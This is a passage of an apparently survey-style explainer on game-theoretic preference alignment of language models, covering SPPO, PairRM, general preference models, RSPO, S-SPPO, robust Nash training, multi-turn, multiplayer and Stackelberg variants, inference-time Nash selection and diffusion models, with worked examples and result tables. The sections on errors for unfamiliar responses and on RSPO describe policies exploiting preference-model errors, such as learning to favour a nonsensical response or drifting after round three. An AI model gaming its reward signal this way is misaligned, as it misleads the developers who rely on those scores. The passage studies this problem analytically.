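Munos and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to serve as their preference model. They prompted it to compare two summaries by answering 1 or 2, converted its raw score for one token into a probability, and trained it on 92,820 human comparisons. At its best, the 3-billion-parameter version agreed with 78% of human choices on a high-confidence test set, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. An 11-billion-parameter version was only slightly better. The two-point lead may exist because summaries are easier to compare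 side by side, so it doesn't show that human preferences contain cycles.

PairRM, the 0.4-billion-parameter model used in the SPPO experiments, comes from *LLM-Blender* (2023). It reads the prompt and both responses together, gives each response a score specific to that pair, and uses the difference as its confidence. A response's score can change with its opponent, so PairRM can produce cycles. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) found cycles in 1.4% of triples of real model outputs, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each pair. The closest Bradley-Terry fit differed from PairRM's probabilities by an average of 3.1 percentage points. One fixed score per response could therefore reproduce most of PairRM's predictions in this test, and some of the cycles may be PairRM's errors.

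Prompting a general model, as Rosset and colleagues did with GPT-4 Turbo, requires no training. However, the policy then learns to match that model's preferences, including any preference for long answers.

### Why the order of the responses matters

Language models process text in order, so swapping the two responses can change the prediction. According to *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, shuffling the order during training reduces this effect but leaves the predictions highly asymmetric.

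Suppose a model gives y a 70% chance of winning when y comes first, and gives y′ a 45% chance when y′ comes first. The two chances add up to 115%, so the game is no longer constant-sum. The fix described earlier is to average the predictions from both orders. The second prediction implies a 55% chance for y, so the average is 62.5% for y and 37.5% for y′.

A bias that raised every win rate equally would do no harm in self-play, because the updates depend only on differences between win rates. But position bias may matter more in close contests. If coming first adds 0.5 to the log-odds, a 50% chance of winning rises to 62%, while a 95% chance rises only to 97%. If one response has an even chance against every opponent, and another has a 95% chance against half of them and a 5% chance against the rest, both have a true win rate of 50%. But if both are always shown first, the evenly matched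 response gains 12 points and the other only 2.

Averaging both orders doubles the cost, so comparing five responses with each other takes 20 queries instead of 10.

### Does the model depend on its training data?

Munos and colleagues argue that pairwise models are more robust than reward models to changes in the training data. In the earlier cycle with three raters, the best-fitting scores changed when response a became more common in the data, even though the raters' preferences stayed the same. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever Bradley-Terry cannot represent the preferences exactly, some other mix of the same responses leads to different scores, even with unlimited data.

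The ideal prediction of a pairwise model doesn't depend on the mix of responses in the comparison data. Developers who alternate between training the policy and collecting comparisons could therefore keep training the same preference model on new comparisons, instead of relearning a reward model each time.

This argument assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit every pair. With finite data, a pairwise model may need more comparisons than a reward model, since 100 responses form 4,950 pairs but a reward model only has to learn 100 scores. If preferences roughly follow the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model could be more accurate on pairs that the data rarely cover.

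### Representing a cycle on a circle

The general preference model, introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, is antisymmetric by construction and processes each response only once. It converts each response into a list of numbers called an embedding. In the simplest version, the embedding is a point (u, v) on a circle of radius 1, and the log-odds that y beats y′ are

s(y ≻ y′) = λ · (u · v′ − v · u′) = λ · sin(θ′ − θ).

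Here θ and θ′ are the angles of the two points. The model calculates λ from the prompt, and λ sets how decisive the preferences are. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of s, a property called skew-symmetry, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Each response beats those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it.

Placing a at 0°, b at 120° and c at 240° represents the three raters' cycle. Response a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each with log-odds of 0.866 · λ. With λ = 0.80, the favored response in each pair wins two thirds of the time, as in the original example. If all the responses lie within half a circle, the same formula gives a consistent ranking.

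Larger embeddings sum the results from several circles, each with its own λ. With enough circles, the model can represent any antisymmetric table of log-odds. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to an older generalisation of expected-utility theory that allows preference cycles.

On the four artificial sets of cyclic preferences described earlier, the general preference model was 100% accurate, while Bradley-Terry models scored between 50% and 63%. A Bradley-Terry model ranks responses, and no ranking can get more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so 63% is close to the highest score such a model could get, although *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* compares these scores to random guessing. The test also reused the training data set with different pairs, so it shows that the general preference model can represent cycles, but not how well it predicts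 unfamiliar ones.

The evidence from ordinary preferences is mixed. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the general preference model raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% when built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and from 90.6% to 91.9% on Llama 3.1 8B. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found almost no advantage on the newer RewardBench 2. With Gemma, the best general preference model scored 56.4% and Bradley-Terry scored 55.9%. With Llama, both scored 70.1%.

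Switching from a Bradley-Terry model to the general preference model also did not clearly improve the trained policies. With 2-billion-parameter preference models, the switch raised SPPO's raw AlpacaEval win rate after three rounds from 42.1% to 45.6%. But answers became 17% longer, and the length-controlled win rate fell from 40.0% to 36.1%.

### Errors on unfamiliar responses

If a preference model is within ε of the true probability for every pair, a Nash policy of the learned game truly wins at least 1/2 − ε of comparisons against any opponent, because it wins at least half according to the model. Accuracy on a test set does not guarantee this, because it is an average and a single large error can ruin the policy.

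For example, suppose people have no preference among ordinary responses, and the preference model predicts this correctly. But it also predicts that a nonsensical response z would beat each of them 60% of the time, when people would choose z only 10% of the time. The Nash policy then always answers z. If the reference policy almost never produces z, testing the preference model on the reference policy's responses won't reveal the problem.

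A KL penalty can prevent this if it is strong enough. Against any opponent, the preference model gives z a win rate 0.1 higher than every other response, so the regularised equilibrium multiplies z's odds under the reference policy by e^(0.1/τ). If the reference policy produces z once in a million responses, the equilibrium produces it 2% of the time at τ = 0.01 and 99.8% of the time at τ = 0.005.

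SPPO does not penalize the policy for moving away from the original model. In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) ran SPPO on Mistral 7B for up to nine rounds instead of three. The length-controlled win rate peaked at 29.2% in the third round. They suspect that the policy then began to exploit PairRM's errors, though they did not test this directly with human judges.

### Which penalty works best?

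Tang and colleagues' method, RSPO, adds a penalty for leaving the reference policy to the SPPO loss. Unlike Nash-MD, it doesn't require samples from a geometric mixture, so developers can choose among several penalties:

- *Reverse KL*, KL(π ‖ μ), is the usual penalty. It averages log(π/μ) over the policy's own responses, so it mainly discourages responses that the reference policy rarely gives.
- *Forward KL*, KL(μ ‖ π), averages over the reference policy's responses and discourages the policy from dropping any of them.
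- *Chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio π/μ instead of its logarithm. A response that has become 1,000 times as likely contributes about 1,000 instead of 6.9.

The table shows results for Mistral 7B after three rounds. Self-BLEU measures how much 16 answers to the same prompt overlap, so lower values mean more variety.

| Penalty | Length-controlled win rate | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 28.5% | 0.758 |
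| Chi-squared | 30.0% | 0.739 |
| Reverse KL | 34.2% | 0.691 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 35.4% | 0.714 |

Strengthening the forward KL penalty shortened answers and lowered the raw win rate, so Tang and colleagues combined a small amount of it with reverse KL. They proved that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with the chosen penalty, but only under a convexity condition that they believe forward KL violates.

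It is unclear whether RSPO works by keeping the policy close to the reference model. Stronger reverse KL penalties made answers longer, even though the reference model's answers were shorter than SPPO's. The penalty also looks very weak. The combined version set the reverse KL strength to 0.5. If it kept SPPO's step size of 1,000, the gradient of the loss implies τ = 0.5/2,000 = 0.00025, compared with the 0.008 that Munos and colleagues used for Nash-MD. Either a penalty this small has a surprisingly large effect, or the software scales the terms differently from the formula. Tuning may also explain some of the gain, since Tang and colleagues tuned the penalty for each starting model but ran SPPO with its default settings.

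### Overconfidence about similar responses

Preference models can also be wrong about ordinary responses. In *S-SPPO*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that PairRM often predicts a decisive winner between two responses that mean almost the same thing. SPPO then makes a large update based on a difference that may not matter.

Their method, S-SPPO, measures the similarity S of the two responses with a separate text-embedding model, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then moves the estimated win rate towards one half:

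new target = 1/2 + (1 − S) · (estimated win rate − 1/2).

If the estimate is 0.9, the target becomes 0.78 for responses with a similarity of 0.3, and 0.52 for responses with a similarity of 0.95. Applying this formula to each pairwise probability preserves antisymmetry, because the similarity is the same in either order. It also keeps the winner of each pair the same unless S = 1, so a response that beats all others normally still does. Chen and colleagues instead apply the formula to the average win rates of the best and worst responses, using the similarity between those two.

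The weakness is that similar texts can differ greatly in quality. If two solutions to a mathematics problem are identical except for the final digit, S-SPPO would barely distinguish the correct one from the incorrect one.

S-SPPO also penalizes the policy when its internal representations of the two responses are too similar, to help it keep telling them apart. On Llama 3 8B, adjusting the targets alone raised the length-controlled win rate from 44.8% to 46.2%, the penalty alone raised it to 45.2%, and both together raised it to 47.5%. These gains are small relative to the sampling error for 805 prompts.

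RSPO and S-SPPO both build on SPPO with PairRM and the UltraFeedback prompts. Their reported length-controlled scores, under a different judge setup from the one in the previous paragraph, are:

| Starting model | Before training | SPPO | S-SPPO | RSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 17.1% | 28.5% | 30.8% | 35.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.9% | 38.8% | 41.0% | 43.7% |

On Arena-Hard, the Llama model's score fell from 31.0% to 29.8% between the first and third rounds of SPPO. With S-SPPO, it rose from 30.0% to 31.5%. This is consistent with the claim that S-SPPO makes training more stable, but the changes are too small to confirm it.

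### Changing the preference model during training

A general preference model with one circle cannot represent a cycle together with a response that beats everything in it. To lose to that response, all the others must lie within the same half-turn, where they form a ranking instead of a cycle. Huang and colleagues prove that adding circles helps, but that for any fixed number of circles, there is some cycle the model cannot represent together with an overall winner. Missing such a winner would be a serious error, because the Nash policy should always choose it.

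Their hybrid model therefore adds a Bradley-Terry score to the general preference model. In theory, any antisymmetric table of log-odds splits uniquely into a ranking part and a purely cyclic part. Suppose a beats b with log-odds of 1.2, b beats c with 0.9, and c beats a with 0.6. The ranking part gives a score of 0.2 to a and −0.1 each to b and c. The cyclic part adds 0.9 to each of the log-odds for a over b, b over c, and c over a.

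The accompanying training method, DSPPO, runs SPPO with preferences that change between rounds. In the main experiments, the log-odds in round t are

(1 + 1/√t) · ranking part + (1 − 1/√t) · cyclic part.

The first round ignores the cycle and doubles the ranking part. By the third round, the ranking part has a weight of 1.58 and the cycle 0.42. Huang and colleagues prove that the average policy still approaches the Nash policy of the full preferences at a rate of 1/√T, because the distortion shrinks fast enough. But their experiments lasted only three rounds. In the example, c beats a in the full preferences, but a would beat c in the first three rounds and tie with it in the fourth, and c would win only from the fifth.

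The hybrid model scored 57.6% on RewardBench 2 with Gemma, 1.2 points above the best alternative, and 71.0% with Llama, 0.9 points above. When the Gemma version supplied the preferences, DSPPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.8% on AlpacaEval, compared with 43.0% for SPPO with the same model. But with the Llama version, ordinary SPPO scored higher than DSPPO on MT-Bench after two rounds, 8.42 to 8.14.

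DSPPO gave the cyclic part less than half its normal weight in every round, so these results don't show that it benefits from modelling cycles. The separation between the cyclic part and the ranking was also imperfect. The cyclic part contains no ranking information only if the embeddings average zero, but in one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51).

### Preparing for the worst plausible preferences

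Ahmed and colleagues treat the learned preferences as an estimate. Their method, Robust Nash Alignment, looks for the policy with the best worst-case payoff when an adversary chooses both the opponent and the preferences. The adversary can change any of the pairwise preference probabilities, as long as the KL divergences between the new and estimated probabilities sum to at most a budget ρ.

Because all pairs share this budget, slim majorities are the most vulnerable. Turning a 53% preference into an even split takes 0.002 from the budget, while doing the same to an 80% preference takes 0.22. The method therefore avoids relying on advantages that a little noise could reverse.

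Finding the exact worst combination of opponent and preferences is computationally hard in general. Ahmed and colleagues instead solve an approximate game with four players: the policy, its opponent, the preferences, and a penalty for changing the preferences. The average policy approaches the best worst-case payoff at a rate of 1/√T, up to an error whose bound is at least ρ/(4τ). At ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.05, that is 1, the largest possible difference between two win rates, so the guarantee rules nothing out at these settings unless a stricter condition removes the error term.

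In one test, Ahmed and colleagues used those settings on 60 small cyclic games, though with a training procedure that the theorem doesn't cover. Compared with ordinary Nash training, the robust policy improved the worst-case payoff in every game, by 0.031 on average, and closed 96% of the gap to the best possible value. But overly cautious policies, trained for ρ = 0.4 when the actual budget was only 0.05, did worse than ordinary Nash policies in all 60 games.

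They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarise Reddit posts, using preferences from PairRM. Three language models not used in training then judged its summaries against those from Nash-MD. The table shows how often each judge preferred the robust version on 1,000 prompts.

| Judge | Trained with ρ = 0.01 | Trained with ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 57.7% | 61.5% |
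| Nemotron 3 | 49.2% | 73.2% |

The robust version won clearly in five of the six comparisons, but it changed the opponent as well as adding uncertainty about preferences. Nash-MD played against a mixture of the current and reference policies, while the robust version played against a separately trained opponent. To find out which change helped, researchers would need to train a policy against such an opponent while keeping PairRM's preferences fixed.

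## What changes when the game has more turns, more players or a first mover?

In the games described so far, two players each give a single response without seeing the other's. Researchers have also studied games with longer conversations, more opponents, or a player who answers second.

### Judging a whole conversation

A rater who compares single replies may prefer an immediate answer over a clarifying question, even if the question would have led to a better answer later. Shani and colleagues therefore collect preferences between complete conversations. Their algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), uses these preferences to determine which replies to encourage.

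The objective is the same as in the regularised game, except that P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a rater prefers a conversation with π to one with π′, and the KL divergences compare distributions over whole conversations. Each divergence equals the expected sum of the divergences at every turn. The user's replies add nothing to it, because their probabilities given the conversation so far are the same under either policy.

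MTPO gives each possible reply y a value that depends on the conversation so far, x:

Q_t(x, y) = E[P(finished conversation ≻ π_t) − τ · (KL penalties over the remaining turns)],

where the current policy π_t continues the conversation after y. The opponent's conversation starts from the opening prompt, not from x, because the policy has to beat opponents who might never have reached x. Each turn then gets the online mirror descent update, with this value in place of the win rate:

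π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x)^(1−ητ) · μ(y | x)^(ητ) · exp(η · Q_t(x, y)).

Suppose a policy answers immediately half the time and asks a clarifying question the other half. If we ignore the penalties, conversations with an immediate answer win 45% of comparisons with the policy's own conversations. After a question, 70% of users supply useful details, and those conversations win 70% of the time. The other 30% lose patience, and their conversations win 20% of the time. Asking therefore has a value of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.55, and with η = 1 the update multiplies the odds of asking by e^0.1, or about 1.11.

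These separate updates improve the policy as a whole because the difference between two policies' payoffs is a sum of differences in value at each turn. Shani and colleagues use this fact to prove the last-iterate convergence mentioned earlier. For language models, they train a second network to predict the value at each turn and use policy gradients to update the policy. A variant, MTPO-τ, uses Nash-MD's geometric mixture.

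In the main experiment, a 770-million-parameter model played a teacher and another model played a student with a preferred way of learning. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, supplied the training preferences. Each method had three training runs. A smaller model then judged 1,600 conversations per comparison.

| Method | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against multi-turn RLHF |
|---|---|---|
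| Single-turn RLHF | 83.6% | 39.9% |
| Single-turn Nash-MD | 65.3% | 32.8% |
| Multi-turn RLHF | 78.8% | – |
| MTPO | 90.9% | 56.7% |
| MTPO-τ | 90.7% | 58.8% |

Nash-MD did worse than RLHF when the feedback was on single turns. The game-based approach helped only when the feedback covered whole conversations. Shani and colleagues suspect that preferences between single turns were inaccurate and that the errors did more harm to Nash-MD, which moved further from the starting model.

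With Gemini Ultra as the judge, MTPO-τ beat multi-turn RLHF in 71% of comparisons, and in 86% when both used a 3-billion-parameter model. Gemini Ultra also supplied the training preferences, so these results show that MTPO-τ learned its judge's criteria well, but they don't show that real students would prefer the lessons.

In a second experiment, a car dealer negotiated with a simulated customer, and the sale price was the true reward. Using models learned from preference data, MTPO averaged 58.6 and multi-turn RLHF averaged 53.2. The preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so MTPO's lead cannot come from handling cyclic preferences. Shani and colleagues suggest that the preference model may have generalised better than the reward model.

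### Playing against several opponents

Wu, Huang and colleagues argue that a policy trained against one opponent at a time can overfit to that opponent and oscillate. In their Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization (MNPO), each of n players maximises

P(π_i ≻ all the others) − τ · KL(π_i ‖ μ),

where P is the probability that a rater prefers player i's response to the group of responses from the other players. Their update uses average pairwise win rates instead of this group comparison:

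new π_i(y) ∝ (geometric mean of the others' policies at y) · exp(η · average of P(y ≻ π_j) over the others).

The convergence guarantee requires all players to share one preference model. If they also start with the same policy, their policies stay identical. The geometric mean is then the current policy, the average win rate is the win rate against that policy, and the update is ordinary multiplicative weights. The average policy converges to the same two-player Nash policy as in SPO, at the same 1/√T rate, so the extra players don't improve the guarantee.

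Comparing all players' responses together, rather than in pairs, could change the equilibrium. Suppose 60% of people prefer a to b, there are three players and no KL penalty, and identical responses split their votes equally. If all three players always answer a, each wins a third of the time, but a player who switches to b wins 40% of the time. The two-player Nash policy of always answering a is therefore not an equilibrium here. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player answers a with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.2, so the minority's preferred response still appears.

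But this equilibrium protects a player only when at most one opponent switches policy. If one opponent always answers a and the other always answers b, a player who follows the 80–20 policy wins only 28% of the time, less than an equal one-third share. A two-player Nash policy, by contrast, wins at least half the time against any opponent. The MNPO update would not find the 80–20 policy, because answer a always has the higher pairwise win rate.

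In practice, the other players are earlier versions of the policy. Training pairs come from the current policy, and the earlier versions affect the loss only through the log-probabilities they assign to those pairs, so they act more as anchors than as opponents. INPO is the special case with two anchors, the current policy and the original reference.

This version of MNPO scored 57.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and INPO, trained from the same Gemma 2 9B model, scored 56.1%. That difference is well within sampling error. MNPO's lead on Arena-Hard was larger, at 52.3% to 48.0%. The improvement cannot come from representing cyclic preferences, because a single reward model supplied the preferences.

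Wu, Huang and colleagues also trained players with three different reward models. One player's gain then no longer equals the others' loss, so the convergence proof does not apply. The resulting policies scored between 56.0% and 59.6% on AlpacaEval.

### Letting one player answer second

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the assumption that the players answer without seeing each other's response. A *leader* π answers first, and a *follower* ω sees that answer before giving its own. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. The objective is

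max over π of min over ω of E[P(y ≻ y′)] − τ_L · KL(π ‖ μ) + τ_F · KL(ω ‖ ω_ref),

where y comes from the leader, y′ comes from the follower's distribution given y, and ω_ref is the follower's reference policy.

Suppose 40% of people rank three responses A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B 65% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. Without penalties, the follower answers A with C, B with A, and C with B. The leader therefore wins 40% of the time with A, 35% with B and 25% with C, so it always chooses A. The Nash policy instead chooses A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%.

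| Policy | Worst-case win rate if the opponent cannot see the response | Worst-case win rate if the opponent can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Nash policy | 50% | 34.5% |
| Leader (always A) | 40% | 40% |

The leader's answer is harder to improve on once it is known, but the leader is not guaranteed to win half the time. Pásztor and colleagues consider its consistency an advantage where users need a decisive answer. But a small change in the population can reverse its choice. If the second group grew slightly larger than the first, the leader would switch entirely from A to B, while the Nash probabilities would change only gradually. If one response beats all others, the leader and the Nash policy both always give it.

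### Why the sequential game is easier to solve

When the follower already knows the leader's answer, its best reply does not depend on how often the leader gives that answer. This removes the circularity that makes ordinary self-play difficult. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, derive the solution for a general payoff. With preferences as the payoff, it is

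- ω*(y′ | y) ∝ ω_ref(y′ | y) · exp(P(y′ ≻ y)/τ_F)
- π*(y) ∝ μ(y) · Z(y)^(−τ_F/τ_L)

where Z(y) is the sum that normalises the follower's formula. Z(y) is large when the follower has good replies to y, so the leader avoids such answers. In the example, with uniform reference policies and both penalties at 0.1, the leader gives A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15.

Pásztor and colleagues' StackelbergGDA algorithm updates both players by gradient steps, with larger steps for the follower. It has a guarantee only for the average policy. Formenti and colleagues prove that the latest policies converge linearly under SMIDA, a mirror descent version, if the follower learns faster than the leader and the updates are exact.

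They use SMIDA for a different purpose, to find errors in preference models. They train the follower to find replies that make five preference models disagree, and the leader to prevent this. After training, 9.6% of the pairs generated both caused high disagreement and reversed the verdict of a language model standing in for human judges, up from 4.4%. Developers could send such pairs to human raters, though the researchers have not tested whether this improves the preference models.

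Other methods assign the leader and follower roles differently. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes STA-RLHF as a game in which the language model leads and the reward model follows.

### Using the follower to improve answers

The follower is also useful after training, because it has learned to produce a response that people prefer to the one it is given. Suppose the three groups are equally large and a user wants A. Two samples from the Nash policy include A 56% of the time, and three include it 70% of the time. If the leader answers at random and the follower then replies to each previous answer, the figures are 67% and 100%, because each reply is the next answer in the cycle and the first three answers are all different. Sampling from the Nash policy and discarding repeats would work equally well here, but repeats are harder to recognise among long texts.

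Pásztor and colleagues use one language model as both leader and follower. To make it act as the follower, they show it the leader's answer and ask for an improvement. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B this way and compared it with the same model trained by Nash-MD-PG, using the preference model from training as the judge. The leader tied with Nash-MD-PG at 50.3%, and the follower beat it with 59.4%.

The follower's answers take two generations instead of one, so some advantage is expected. But a second generation alone did not help Nash-MD-PG. When it was asked to improve its own answers, the new versions won only 49.3% of comparisons with the originals, while the trained follower's revisions of the same answers won 60.0%.

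They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. IFEval, in the last column, tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required format.

| Model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8% | 14.3% | 67.5% |
| DPO | 33.4% | 40.2% | 75.2% |
| Leader | 35.0% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
| Follower | 44.6% | 34.5% | 61.9% |

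The follower beat DPO by 11 points with the length adjustment but lost by almost 6 without it, so the comparison depends heavily on that adjustment. Revising answers also made the model worse at following exact instructions. The starting model had the same problem when asked to revise, possibly because of the longer context.

### Finding an equilibrium without retraining

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, leave the language model unchanged and solve a small game for each prompt. This works even for models that developers can use only through an online service. Their first method, Best-of-Nash, has three steps:

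1. Sample N responses from the model.
2. Compare every pair with a preference model.
3. Find the Nash policy over these N responses and draw the final answer from it.

The third step is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. It chooses probabilities π(y_j) that maximise v, subject to

Σ_j π(y_j) · P(y_j ≻ y_i) ≥ v for every sampled response y_i.

If one sample beats all the others, Best-of-Nash returns it. A second method, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces Best-of-Nash's linear program with the same optimistic updates as ONPO and averages the resulting policies. The updates can be exact because the game has only N responses. With N = 64, both methods need 2,016 pairwise comparisons per prompt, which could take far more compute than generating one answer.

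Hosseini and colleagues prove that the duality gap of Best-of-Nash, measured against every possible response and the true preferences, is at most 3 · ε · C if the number of samples, N, is at least 4 · C · ln(2/ε). Here ε is the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs from the original model, and C equals one divided by the probability of the rarest response. With ten equally likely responses and ε = 0.01, the best opponent wins at most 65% of comparisons, and the guarantee requires 212 samples. For long texts, C is so large that the bound gives no useful limit.

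No method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. An error on one rare pair can change which response should win, yet barely affect the average error.

In the experiments, each method chose from 64 responses by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A separate language model compared the chosen responses with reference answers for 100 prompts from each data set. Draws counted as half a win.

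| Method | TL;DR (summaries) | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response, no selection | 62.9% | 44.1% | 23.9% |
| Best-of-Nash | 73.5% | 68.8% | 48.8% |
| Nash Mirror Descent | 73.1% | 67.8% | 46.7% |

On the summaries, both methods roughly matched a version of the model trained with DPO on the other two data sets. Because that version was not trained on the summaries, the comparison does not show that choosing among samples can replace training on the task itself. Neither method can find a good answer that the original model almost never produces.

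### Image models

Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many steps. The probability of a finished image is hard to calculate because many sequences of steps can lead to it. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies INPO's update to the whole sequence, while the preference depends only on the final image. To avoid calculating every step during training, the method uses one randomly chosen step per image and estimates the log-ratios from how accurately each model predicts the noise.

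Hu and colleagues' method, Diff.-NPO, keeps INPO's two anchors but replaces its squared loss with DPO's logistic loss. They generate eight images and train on the best and the worst, although the proof requires random pairs. The INPO experiments also departed from the proof in this way. The logistic loss performed better in Hu and colleagues' tests, but it does not restore INPO's guarantee.

They trained two open image models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. On prompts from the Pick-a-Pic data set, Diff.-NPO's images beat those of the original models 78.5% and 77.7% of the time, averaged over five automatic scores, compared with 74.8% and 74.2% for online DPO. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, giving the current and reference policies equal weight as anchors worked best overall. They had also used the same five scores to rank the training images, so the results do not show whether people would see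 the same improvement.
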